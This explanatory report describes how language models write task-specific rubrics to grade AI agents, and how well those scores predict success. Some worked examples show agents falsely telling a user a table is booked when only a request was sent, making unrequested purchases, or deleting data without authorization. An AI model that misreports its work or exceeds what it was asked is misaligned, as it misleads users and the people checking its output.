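# Grading AI agents against rubrics written by a language model: how it works and whether the scores predict task success

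## What is a task-specific rubric, and what would it mean for its score to predict success?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It clicks and types in a browser, runs code or calls other software, then reads the result and picks its next action. People who build and test agents need to know whether the agent did what the user asked in each of hundreds or thousands of runs, and many of them now use a language model to grade the runs. A model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task, and a model then checks the record of the run against the rubric and adds up the points. This is fairly cheap and can be used on tasks for which nobody has written a test, but it takes experiments to find out how well the score predicts success.

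Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at Luca's for four people on Friday at 7 p.m., on the terrace. The agent opens the restaurant's site and tries to make the booking. The trace, also called a "trajectory" or "transcript", is the full record of this run, including every click and keystroke, every page the site returned, and the agent's closing message to the user. The rubric writer, the model that drafts the criteria, turns the request into items that can be judged separately and gives each one a weight in points. The judge, which may be the same model, reads the trace and decides which items the run met. The rubric score is the share of the points that the run earned. Here is an invented rubric for this request, with two invented runs.

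| Criterion | Points | Run A: fills in the form, never submits it | Run B: books an indoor table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking page of the right restaurant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enters a party of four | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chooses Friday at 7 p.m. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chooses the terrace | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Submits the booking and receives a confirmation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rubric score | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both runs failed despite their fairly high scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The score is a number between 0 and 1, but success is a yes or a no, so converting the score to a verdict requires a further decision, such as a cut-off or a rule that certain criteria are mandatory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two results. The process score grades how well the agent carried out the steps, and the outcome verdict records whether a reasonable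 user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full process credit and fails on outcome.

Even the outcome can be ambiguous. If a user asks for a booking through Resy and the agent uses OpenTable, Rosset and colleagues think the agent succeeded, because the user mainly wanted a table. But they would fail an agent that bought an unrequested warranty along with a product. Someone else could reasonably define success differently, and any judge's measured accuracy depends on the definition.

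### Why use a judge at all?

Another way to grade an agent is to check the outcome directly. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent whose last message says that a flight has been booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which testers can query if they control the environment. WebArena, a benchmark built on self-hosted websites, checks the backend to confirm that an order went through, and OSWorld, which covers whole operating systems, uses scripts to inspect files, settings and databases after the run. For code, testers can run unit tests. Researchers grade a judge against an independent verdict of this kind, called the ground truth, which can come from tests, the state of the environment, an answer key or human labels. The ground truth can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which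 its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and failed the test as written.

On live websites, checking the outcome directly is much harder, since Luca's won't give outside testers access to its reservation system. Testers can instead write rules about what the browser should show, for instance that the run must end at a certain address, but sites change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a web-task collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes the same problem with tests on live sites. Writing the checks also takes a lot of work, and *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long search tasks, describes writing a grading script for each task by hand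 as "prohibitively demanding".

Directly checking the outcome of a booking or purchase may also be unsafe, because it requires placing a real order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, using a browser extension and a monitoring server to block the final request before it left the machine. Human annotators first had to complete every task themselves to identify that request. Because the request is blocked, there is no reservation to look up, and a judge has to work from the trace and the intercepted form data.

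People can read the traces themselves, and Anthropic considers human graders the gold standard, though expensive and slow. Xue and colleagues had at least two annotators review each trace from six agents on 300 tasks, with a third to settle disagreements.

### One rubric for everything, or one for each task

A judge can grade every run on the same scales, such as helpfulness and efficiency from 1 to 5, or use a rubric written for the specific task. Google Cloud, whose evaluation service offers both, calls the fixed kind "static" and the kind that a model generates for each prompt "adaptive". In an example from its documentation, the task is to write a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article on renewable energy. The service generates three tests: the response summarizes the article, has exactly four sentences, and keeps an optimistic tone. A response whose last sentence brings up trouble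 with the electricity grid passes the first two and fails the third, so it scores 66.7%.

In the restaurant example, a task-specific rubric can include the terrace as a criterion. No fixed rubric mentions a terrace, so a judge using one has to work out that it matters, and may not. However, scores from task-specific rubrics aren't directly comparable across tasks. A 0.7 on three criteria need not reflect the same shortfall as a 0.7 on fourteen, and the difficulty of the list depends on who wrote it. People can also write task-specific rubrics, and experts do for some benchmarks, but this report is about those that a model writes, usually from the task description alone.

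Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from educational assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Most of the lists that models write for agent tasks are atomic or close to it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, see a practical benefit in separate criteria because one can measure agreement on each and find out which are unreliable.

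### Early history

Rubrics come from the grading of students. Language models first applied them with fixed criteria. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a human-written definition of a quality such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and had it rate news summaries from 1 to 5. In February 2024 Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues (2024), in *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment*, had the model choose the criteria too. Their system, AgentEval, has a critic agent that proposes criteria from a task description and some successful and failed solutions, and a quantifier agent that rates each solution on them. In May Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications*, added a verifier agent to remove criteria whose ratings were unstable or did not distinguish a solution from a copy with a quarter of its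 sentences deleted. AgentEval still set criteria for a whole application rather than for each task. It used the same four (clarity, efficiency, error analysis and completeness) for all 120 competition mathematics problems. The second paper lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations.

Evaluations of web agents began using criteria specific to each task in 2025. WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, first extracts "key points" from the task description, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search. It then selects the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) has a model turn each task into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and filter out the redundant ones before grading.

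### Three claims under one phrase

"The rubric score predicts success" can mean three things. It can mean that the score separates successful runs from failed ones, which is what someone needs to discard failed runs from a set of training data. It can mean that grading many runs yields the agent's true success rate, which a company needs when deciding whether an agent is good enough to release. Or it can mean that the scores put several agents in the right order, which is enough for a company choosing between two agents. A perfect judge's scores would predict success in all three senses, but real judges make mistakes, so evidence for one sense may provide very little support for another.

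A judge can make two kinds of error on a single run. A false pass is a success verdict on a failed run, and a false fail is a failure verdict on a successful one. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on judges that inspect the machine as well as the trace, gives a real example of each. In the first, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips, but both of the judges used for comparison passed the run. In the second, the agent queued media in the requested order, but only the app's playback database showed this. Both comparison judges failed the run.

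Counting errors can be misleading because most agents fail at most hard tasks. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeeded. A judge that fails every run without reading it would make 20 mistakes, and another that checks each run against a rubric might make ten.

| | Judge that fails every run | Judge that checks a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 0 | 15 |
| False fails | 20 | 5 |
| False passes | 0 | 5 |
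| Failed runs failed | 80 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.69 |
| Success rate according to the judge (true rate: 20%) | 0% | 20% |

The first judge is useless and 80% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance given how often each of them passes runs, and divides by the most that could remain:

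kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that fails everything, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0. For the other judge, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one published example, Bhonsle and colleagues report 73.68% accuracy for their checklist judge on 38 programming tasks, ten points above a simpler judge. But the agent had succeeded on 28 of the 38 tasks, so a judge that passed every run would have had the same accuracy.

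Error rates also need checking, because similar names are used in the literature for rates with different denominators. The five false passes in the table are 5% of all runs, about 6% of the runs that failed the task, and 25% of the runs that the judge passed. Precision (the share of passed runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge passed) are both 75% here.

These measures require a pass/fail verdict, so applying them to a rubric score requires a cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. For example, 20 successes and 80 failures make 1,600 pairs. If the successful run scores higher in 1,360 of them, with no ties, the AUC is 0.85. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores,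 so halving every score would not change it, and a high AUC does not indicate an agent's success rate.

### Success rates and rankings

In the table, the second judge's five false passes and five false fails cancel out, so its success rate is exactly right even though a quarter of its passes are wrong. Partial cancellation is common. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a WebJudge-style judge on 150 human-labeled traces and reports 86% agreement, 4.7% false passes (7 runs) and 9.3% false fails (14 runs). The judge was wrong on 21 runs, but its success rate was off by only 7 runs, or 4.7 percentage points.

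ClawBench has a far more extreme case. Its judge compares each trace with a human's run of the same task and uses no model-written rubric, but the same arithmetic would apply to a judge that did. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge gave the model GPT-5.4 a success rate of 6.54% and human reviewers gave it 8.50%, with 84.97% agreement. Out of 153 runs, that is 10 passes by the judge, 13 by the humans and 23 disagreements. Since 10 and 13 make 23, the judge and the humans did not pass any of the same runs. Kappa is about −0.08, slightly worse than chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, kappa works out to about 0.85, but the two success rates were also within two points of each other, so the success rates alone would not distinguish the two cases.

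A judge can rank agents correctly even when it gets their success rates wrong. If it misses half of every agent's successes and makes no other mistake, agents with true rates of 40%, 30% and 20% score 20%, 15% and 10%, which keeps them in the right order. But when agents are close together, an error of only two points can swap them. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade three research agents against the same 931 expert-written criteria. Both judges ranked Gemini's agent first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, but one gave OpenAI's agent 0.620 and the other gave it 0.771. The benchmark's creators had used an older judge, which put OpenAI's agent narrowly ahead of Gemini's. The comparison had no ground truth, so it can't show which judge was right about either the order or the scores.

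The usual measure of how well rubric scores rank agents is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between those scores and the true success rates. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their order. Either can mislead when there are few agents, since a random ordering of three matches the true order one time in six. Correlations over single items measure something different. For example, the 0.514 that Liu and colleagues report for G-Eval is a Spearman correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. For WebJudge, Xue and colleagues sensibly report separate results for each claim, with roughly 85% agreement on runs, an average gap of 3.8 points in success rate, and a comparison of the rankings.

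### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Developers often vouch for a judge by showing that it gives the same verdict twice, or that several judges agree. This is evidence of reliability, but not of validity, which is whether the verdict tracks what it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. When the edit altered only the wording or format, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When it altered how far the claim overreached, so that the verdict should have changed, it did so only 31.9% of the time. That figure may not carry over to agent traces, but the paper also proves that any judge can be steady under irrelevant edits and still miss the relevant ones, just as a thermometer stuck at one reading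 is steady but doesn't register changes in temperature.

Agreement among judges has the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but did not agree well with the humans.

A shared rubric probably makes this worse. If the rubric writer leaves out the terrace, five judges using the same list will see that the restaurant, party and time are right, and all pass a run that booked a table indoors. A sixth judge using that list would most likely miss the error too.

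## How does a language model write the criteria for a task?

Most systems write criteria in roughly the same way. The model reads the task and lists what the user explicitly asked for. It splits those requirements into criteria that a judge can check one at a time, and gives each a weight. Then it, or a second model, removes duplicates and anything the task doesn't call for, and the list stays fixed while the judge grades runs against it. The quality of the rubric seems to matter a lot. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gains in their judge's agreement with human graders to better rubrics, although they call that estimate anecdotal.

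### From a request to a finished rubric

Suppose that the user who wants a table at Luca's adds a fallback: an indoor table will do if the terrace is full. Here is an invented first draft of the kind a model might write:

1. Opens the booking page of Luca's
2. Enters four people, Friday and 7 p.m.
3. Chooses the terrace
4. Chooses an indoor table if the terrace is full
5. Checks the restaurant's reviews
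6. Submits the booking and receives a confirmation
7. The confirmation shows the right day
8. Tells the user the restaurant's address

Item 2 combines several requirements, so an agent that gets only the party size wrong would fail it, just like one that gets everything wrong. The rubric writer should therefore split it. But there is no natural place to stop splitting, and if every item counts equally, splitting one requirement into two items doubles its weight.

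Items 5 and 8 aren't in the request. Rosset and colleagues call such items phantom criteria and found that models often add them. In one of their examples, the task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also asked for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three items, the same run earned 5 of 6 and passed. To prevent this, they told the rubric writer to stick to what the task requires and never to grade on information the user didn't request.

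An agent that picks Saturday fails both item 2 and item 7, so it is penalized twice for one mistake. The same thing happens when a rubric has one item for choosing the right neighborhood and another for searching for hotels there. Rosset and colleagues use a separate model call to find such dependencies, and their judge grades each step on what the agent knew at that point. One of their tasks asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, and lost points for the name but not for looking up the net worth. This grades the agent's process fairly, although its final answer is still wrong.

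Items 3 and 4 can't both hold. The standard example is an order for organic blueberries, or non-organic ones if organic is unavailable. Nobody knows in advance what the shop has in stock, so the rubric writer marks the two criteria as conditional and the judge decides after the run which of them applies. The other one drops out of both the points earned and the points available. With these repairs, the rubric for Luca's looks like this:

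| Criterion | Applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking page of Luca's | Always | 1 |
| Enters a party of four | Always | 2 |
| Chooses Friday at 7 p.m. | Always | 2 |
| Chooses the terrace | Unless the trace shows that the terrace is full | 2 |
| Chooses an indoor table | Only if the trace shows that the terrace is full | 2 |
| Submits the booking and receives a confirmation | Always | 3 |

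Ten points are available whether or not the terrace is full. A run that books indoors earns all ten if the terrace is full and eight if the terrace has room. If both seating criteria always applied, 12 points would be available but no run could earn more than ten, so the maximum score would be 0.83.

The wording of the condition also matters. Suppose the terrace criterion applied only if the trace showed a free terrace table. If an agent booked indoors without checking the terrace, neither seating criterion would apply, and the agent would score 8 out of 8. Making the terrace the default prevents this.

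A rubric can also give points for checking. One task from Rosset and colleagues asks the agent to report the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back, or to say that there are no such flights. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights exist, and 4 for reporting the price if they do. This rubric also shows how weights can go wrong. The flights existed, and the agent earned only 1 of the 4 points for the price, which was what the user wanted to know, but it still scored 10 of 13, or 0.77.

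The last step is to freeze the list. A model given the same prompt twice writes somewhat different criteria, and Rosset and colleagues attribute swings in their judge's kappa between 0.64 and 0.71 to this. If two agents attempting the same booking were graded against different lists, the gap between their scores might come from the rubrics. Some later changes are unavoidable, because the judge has to decide which conditional criteria apply and may need to add criteria for unforeseen side effects. For example, one user wanted a comparison of shipping costs for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart.

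### Auto-Eval Judge's generator and filter

In Bhonsle and colleagues' checklist judge, the criteria generator sticks to the task's explicit requirements and makes as few assumptions as possible. Each yes-or-no question covers a single requirement, so the judge never has to assess nested requirements. The filter is a second model call, which also removes questions that have little to do with the goal. The questions are unweighted, and a final call reads the answers and the evidence and returns one yes or no for the whole task.

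One task asks which city some Vietnamese insect specimens ended up in, and wants the name without abbreviations. The checklist has three questions: whether the agent gave a city name, whether it avoided abbreviations, and whether it identified the city where the specimens are. The agent answered "St. Petersburg". The second question worked as intended, since the judge counted "St." as an abbreviation and failed the run. The other two are weaker. An agent that names no city fails both, and the filter didn't catch this overlap. The third question also restates the task, so a judge can't answer it without finding out where the specimens are. The checklist therefore doesn't break the hard part of the task into smaller checks.

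The team developed the criteria generator by trial and error, according to its version log. The first checklists had "too many sanity checks", and a later version marked failed runs as successful because the checklist was wrong. The only change the log lists for the next version is a new criteria generator, and the number of correct verdicts on 11 programming tasks rose from 6 to 10. The change made no difference on ten general question-answering tasks, where both versions marked the only two successful runs as failures. These samples are tiny and the team was using them to find bugs, so I don't expect the figures to carry over to new tasks.

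Some faults remained after all the revisions. In one puzzle, the agent plays the vampire hunter Van Helsing, sent to investigate a village. The generator took the story literally and wrote criteria that checked whether the agent had traveled to the village and tried to chase the vampire home. The generator also can't write criteria for tasks that come with files or images.

### What the rubric writer gets to see

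Bhonsle's and Rosset's teams both give the rubric writer only the task, as do Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Gecko*, a simulator where agents rehearse tool calls before making them for real. For a task about moving a file, its checklist covers whether the new folder exists in the right place and whether the report is now inside it. The rubric writer can produce this kind of list before any run, and a particular agent's actions can't influence it. The drawback is that the writer has to guess what the environment is like, including whether Luca's takes online bookings for four and whether the site lets guests choose the terrace.

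A model can avoid some of this guesswork by looking at the environment first. For coding tasks, the Agentic Rubrics method has an agent explore the code repository before it writes criteria. A rubric writer could likewise open Luca's booking page first. But exploring takes extra model calls, and a live page may have changed by the time the agent being graded opens it.

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) base rubrics partly on runs by a stronger model. They needed rubrics for about 15,000 invented tool-use tasks on which to train small agents. A large model, Qwen3-235B, plans a workflow for an imagined person, such as an engineer repairing a database. It invents the tools and a behavior that the task forbids, and removes key details from the request so that the agent has to ask a simulated user for them. Because real runs may not follow the planned workflow, the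 large model attempts the task four times, and a model builds the rubric by extracting from these runs the sub-goals and questions to the user that match the workflow. If the runs leave too many steps undone, the researchers discard the task.

In one example, the agent has to put together a family newsletter for an elderly person. The rubric forbids transcribing a recording without checking that it is at most 90 seconds long, and an agent that does so scores zero. The rubric also lists seven sub-goals and five questions that the agent must ask. If the agent avoids the forbidden behavior, its score is the average of the share of sub-goals it reached and the share of questions it asked. Each question is worth 10% of the score and each sub-goal about 7%, only because there are fewer questions.

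Rubrics made this way require things that an agent has done with the tools at hand. They can also turn the stronger model's habits into requirements. One of the five questions in the newsletter rubric is whether the user wants audio narration, and one of the seven sub-goals is to generate it. Read literally, the rubric takes points from an agent whose user declines narration. Requiring narration only if the user wants it would have fixed this.

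Calling the stronger model's runs successful also overstates the evidence. They covered most of a workflow that the same model had planned, but no independent test confirmed that they gave the user what was needed. Lyu and colleagues found that using two, three or four of these runs per task made little difference to the performance of the agents they trained, but that performance is only indirect evidence about the rubrics.

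Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, show the rubric writer the very runs that it will help to grade. Their method trains agents on tasks that have no automatic test. The agent attempts each task six times, and GPT-5.4 builds one rubric for all six runs in three stages:

1. It writes up to 15 criteria from the agent's instructions and the task.
2. It reads each trace and proposes up to ten more, each based on something that the run got wrong or left out.
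3. It merges the candidates into at most 24 criteria, with all six traces in view, and drops any that every run would pass.

After scoring, another filter removes criteria that no run failed. The merged lists are usually short, with about six criteria in the groups the researchers examined.

These criteria can be very specific. One request was to follow the artists of all indie songs in the user's Spotify playlists, and the rubric included a check that the agent had used only the user's own playlists. A writer might not think of that mistake before seeing an agent make it. Another request was to accept all pending Venmo payment requests from coworkers and friends, and the rubric included a check that the agent had checked the funding first. This looks more like a phantom criterion, because the user didn't ask for the check and an agent that skips it still completes the task if the account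 has enough money.

This approach risks fitting the criteria to the trace, and it also makes the rubric unstable. Gandhi and colleagues compared the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote for two different runs of the same task. They had only 24 such pairs of runs, but fewer than half of the criteria matched.

The filters also change what the score means. Suppose six agents book at Luca's while the terrace has room. Five do everything right, and the sixth takes an indoor table. The filters keep only the terrace criterion, because it is the only one that any agent failed. The method scores runs from −1 to 1, and the sixth run gets −1, although it would get 0.8 on the frozen rubric above. That makes sense in training, where only the differences among the six runs matter, but the score can't show how close a run came to success. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the same task can be graded on different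 criteria at different times, and that they have no independent check on whether the criteria describe the task faithfully.

They are stricter about conditions than about the list. If a criterion is about recovering from errors and no error occurred, the judge must mark it as not applicable rather than as a pass. Otherwise the agent would get credit for error recovery it never had to do.

To produce training examples, *ARCO* (2026) gives the model that writes the rubric the whole run and its final reward, and has it write a fixed number of criteria for every step. A model that knows the result can always find a step to blame, and the quota forces it to write criteria even for steps that hardly matter.

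### Yes-or-no items, points and described levels

The same requirement can take several forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the booking for Friday at 7 p.m.? |
| Graded points | Day and time: 2 points if both are right, 1 if only one is |
| Described levels | Accuracy of the booking: 1 = wrong restaurant or day, 3 = right day but half an hour off, 5 = every detail as requested |

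Yes-or-no items are the easiest to check, and the easiest to dispute when the judge gets one wrong. Some evidence suggests that narrow questions also give better verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) splits the correctness of a coding agent's run into three questions: whether it meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of errors. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with each question alone and 78.3% with all three together. The gain is small, and part of it may come from averaging several judgments, which tends to reduce noise, rather than from splitting the question.

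Points allow a grader to give partial credit for work that is almost right. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent miscopied the face-wash brand "Cardon" as "Caron" and lost one point. With a yes-or-no item, the grader would have had to either ignore the error or mark the whole criterion as failed. Graders need to know how much partial credit to give, so the rubric writer adds guidance to each criterion, including what to do if a product is sold out or a site requires a login.

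Levels with written descriptions suit qualities that come in degrees, such as how well an agent recovers from errors. In *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026), a model writes a few weighted dimensions, each with five levels from "broken" to "exemplary". Software then checks that the names of the dimensions differ enough in meaning, that the weights add up to 1 and that no level is blank. If a rubric fails, the model gets one more try before the system uses a template instead. These checks catch malformed rubrics, but not well-formed ones that leave out a requirement of the task.

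### Reusing a rubric for similar tasks

A company testing its agent on 500 restaurant bookings could generate 500 rubrics or reuse one. Ding generates one rubric per type of task, reuses it for every run of that type, and reports that this cuts costs by more than 95% with no loss of quality. That saving can only refer to writing rubrics, because the system makes a separate scoring call for every step on every dimension. A ten-step run scored on five dimensions takes 50 calls, so one more call to write a new rubric would add little. Rosset and colleagues' system likewise uses about 65 model calls on a typical run, two of them to write and check the rubric. The better reason to reuse a rubric is that every run of the same type is then graded against the same standard.

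Criteria become vaguer when one list has to cover every task. Gandhi and colleagues compared their custom rubrics with a fixed list of 21 criteria, which GPT-5.4 had distilled from 720 earlier runs and which they used for all 90 training tasks. The judge marked 10.7% of the verdicts on the fixed list as not applicable, against 1.9% for the custom rubrics. One criterion on the fixed list, about handling dates and times, didn't apply to two thirds of the runs. Of the 6,245 different criteria in the custom rubrics, 84.4% appeared for only one task. That figure is somewhat inflated because a reworded criterion counts as a new one. For example, the rule against exposing passwords and other secrets appears in at least seven wordings.

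Still, no criterion on the fixed list can specify that only the user's own playlists count. The closest is "Applies correct selection logic", which covers this requirement in principle but leaves the judge to work out the correct logic.

*TRCA* (2026) tries to get both benefits by leaving blanks in the criteria. A model writes 15 general checks once for a whole benchmark, and software fills in the details of each task. For example, a check that the form shows the requested party size would take the number four from the user's request. The checks then run without a model, so they take little compute and always give the same answer. But they only work in environments whose state software can read, and they again miss any request that has no matching blank, which might include the terrace.

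## How is a trace checked against the criteria and turned into a score?

Grading a run against a frozen rubric takes four steps. The judge finds the evidence for each criterion and decides whether the run met it. Software then combines the verdicts into a score and compares the score with a cut-off. Here is an invented trace of an agent trying to book the table at Luca's:

1. The agent opens the restaurant's booking page.
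2. It sets the party size to four and the date to Friday.
3. It picks 7 p.m. The page shows that the terrace is full and that indoor tables are free.
4. It chooses an indoor table, enters the user's name and phone number, and clicks "Request a table".
5. The page replies that the restaurant will confirm the request by e-mail.
6. The agent tells the user that the table is booked.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict | Points |
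|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking page of Luca's | Step 1 | Met | 1 of 1 |
| Enters a party of four | Step 2 | Met | 2 of 2 |
| Chooses Friday at 7 p.m. | Steps 2 and 3 | Met | 2 of 2 |
| Chooses the terrace | Step 3: the terrace is full | Not applicable | |
| Chooses an indoor table | Steps 3 and 4 | Met | 2 of 2 |
| Submits the booking and receives a confirmation | Step 5: a request, no confirmation | Not met | 0 of 3 |

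The run scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The user doesn't have a table yet, despite the agent's claim in step 6. A judge that took the closing message as proof would have awarded all ten points.

### Finding the evidence

Real judges make this mistake too. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model audited passing scores that fixed rules had flagged as suspicious, and it rejected 143 of them for lack of evidence. The first judge had often mistaken plausible text for completed work. The audit covered only flagged scores, so the count doesn't give the judge's overall error rate, and the auditor, also a model, may have made mistakes of its own.

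The simplest approach is to show the judge everything. In *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, the judge gets all of the agent's actions and screenshots and checks one criterion per call. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a user's personal computer, uses the same method with up to 100 screenshots per trace. Other systems select the evidence first. Rosset and colleagues, for example, pick the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. This gives the judge less to read, but a bad selection can change the score. Without the screenshot from step 3, the judge would have no evidence that the terrace was full. It would apply the terrace criterion instead of the indoor one, and the run would score 5 out of 10.

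Judges also need a rule for missing evidence. Gandhi and colleagues tell theirs to look for specific moments in the trace before deciding, and to fail a criterion if nothing shows that the run met it. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it can't assess a criterion, and let the user of their software choose how to score that answer. Suppose the trace breaks off before step 5, so the judge can't tell whether a confirmation arrived. If the software counts the criterion as unmet, the run still scores 0.7. If it skips the criterion, which was the default in Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark runs, the run scores 7 out of 7, or 1.0.

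### Turning verdicts into a score

Most systems compute a weighted share:

weighted share = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the run met it, 0 if it didn't, and a value in between for partial credit. Both sums leave out criteria that don't apply, such as the terrace criterion in this run. *SkillCoach* (2026), which grades how agents use their skills, also leaves out whole dimensions that don't apply.

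Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative points for things the agent shouldn't do. They subtract the penalty from the points earned, but don't count it in the total points available, and never let the score fall below 0. If the agent had added a paid wine package to the booking, with a penalty of 2 points, it would have scored (7 − 2) / 10 = 0.5.

With a weighted share, strong results on some criteria can make up for a failure on another, which is known as masking. Ding, who scores several dimensions of a run from 1 to 5, gives the example of an agent that earns a 5 for searching, a 5 for extracting information and a 1 for reasoning. With weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the average is

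0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.8

and the run clears a cut-off of 3.5 even though its reasoning was at the level that Ding's scale calls "broken".

Ding's solution is a separate cut-off for each dimension, such as 3 for reasoning. With these weights, a single cut-off of 4.4 on the average would also catch every run with a dimension below 3, but it would reject a run that scored 4 on everything. The paper offers a short proof that no single cut-off can do the same job as separate ones, but the proof relies on higher scores elsewhere always being able to compensate for a weak one, and they can't because scores stop at 5. On WebArena tasks, the correlation with human ratings was 0.74 with a single cut-off and 0.79 with one for each dimension. The two filters kept different shares of the data, so the figures may not describe the same runs.

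A much stricter rule takes the lowest verdict instead of the average:

minimum = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

With yes-or-no criteria, the result is 1 if the run met every applicable criterion and 0 otherwise. Jang and colleagues report the share of such perfect runs next to the average score. A gate is equally strict, but only about the criteria that someone has marked as must-haves:

gated score = g × weighted share, where g is 1 if the run met every must-have and 0 if it missed any

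*ClawTrack* (2026) uses a safety gate, so an agent that deletes data without authorization scores zero however well it did the rest of the task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a milder rule that caps the weighted average at the lowest score among the critical checks. If reasoning were a critical check in Ding's example, the run's score would drop from 3.8 to 1.

The table shows how these rules apply to three runs for Luca's. In the last run, the agent gets the right table through OpenTable, so it misses the one-point criterion about the restaurant's own page.

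| Run | Weighted share | Minimum | Gate: confirmation | Gate: confirmation and seating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrace full; requests an indoor table, gets no confirmation | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrace free; books an indoor table | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Books the right table through OpenTable | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the OpenTable run gave the user what they wanted, but taking the minimum fails it over a detail. The gate separates it from the other two runs only if seating is a must-have, which someone, usually the rubric writer, has to decide.

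A cut-off of 0.85 on the weighted share would also sort these three runs correctly, but only because of this rubric's point values. If the confirmation were worth one point instead of three, the run with the unconfirmed request would score 7 out of 8, or 0.875, and pass. A cut-off that works for one rubric may therefore fail for another.

### How often is the judge wrong about a single criterion?

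All of this arithmetic depends on the verdicts being right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) is the main study of whether they are. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each consisting of an agent's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding agent's trace in the other 843. The criteria come from existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed any that were subjective, that combined several independent conditions, or that couldn't be settled from the output, so bad criteria shouldn't explain many of the judges' errors. Two groups of people labeled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest.

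People marked 698 of the 843 coding criteria as met, so plain accuracy would flatter a lenient judge. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Always saying yes gets 50%. They tested 18 models, including these:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
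| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Even the best judge was wrong about roughly one criterion in twenty on the reports and one in ten on the coding traces. The humans' error rates were close to these, but the comparison favors the humans because the final labels were based on their answers. The judges tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

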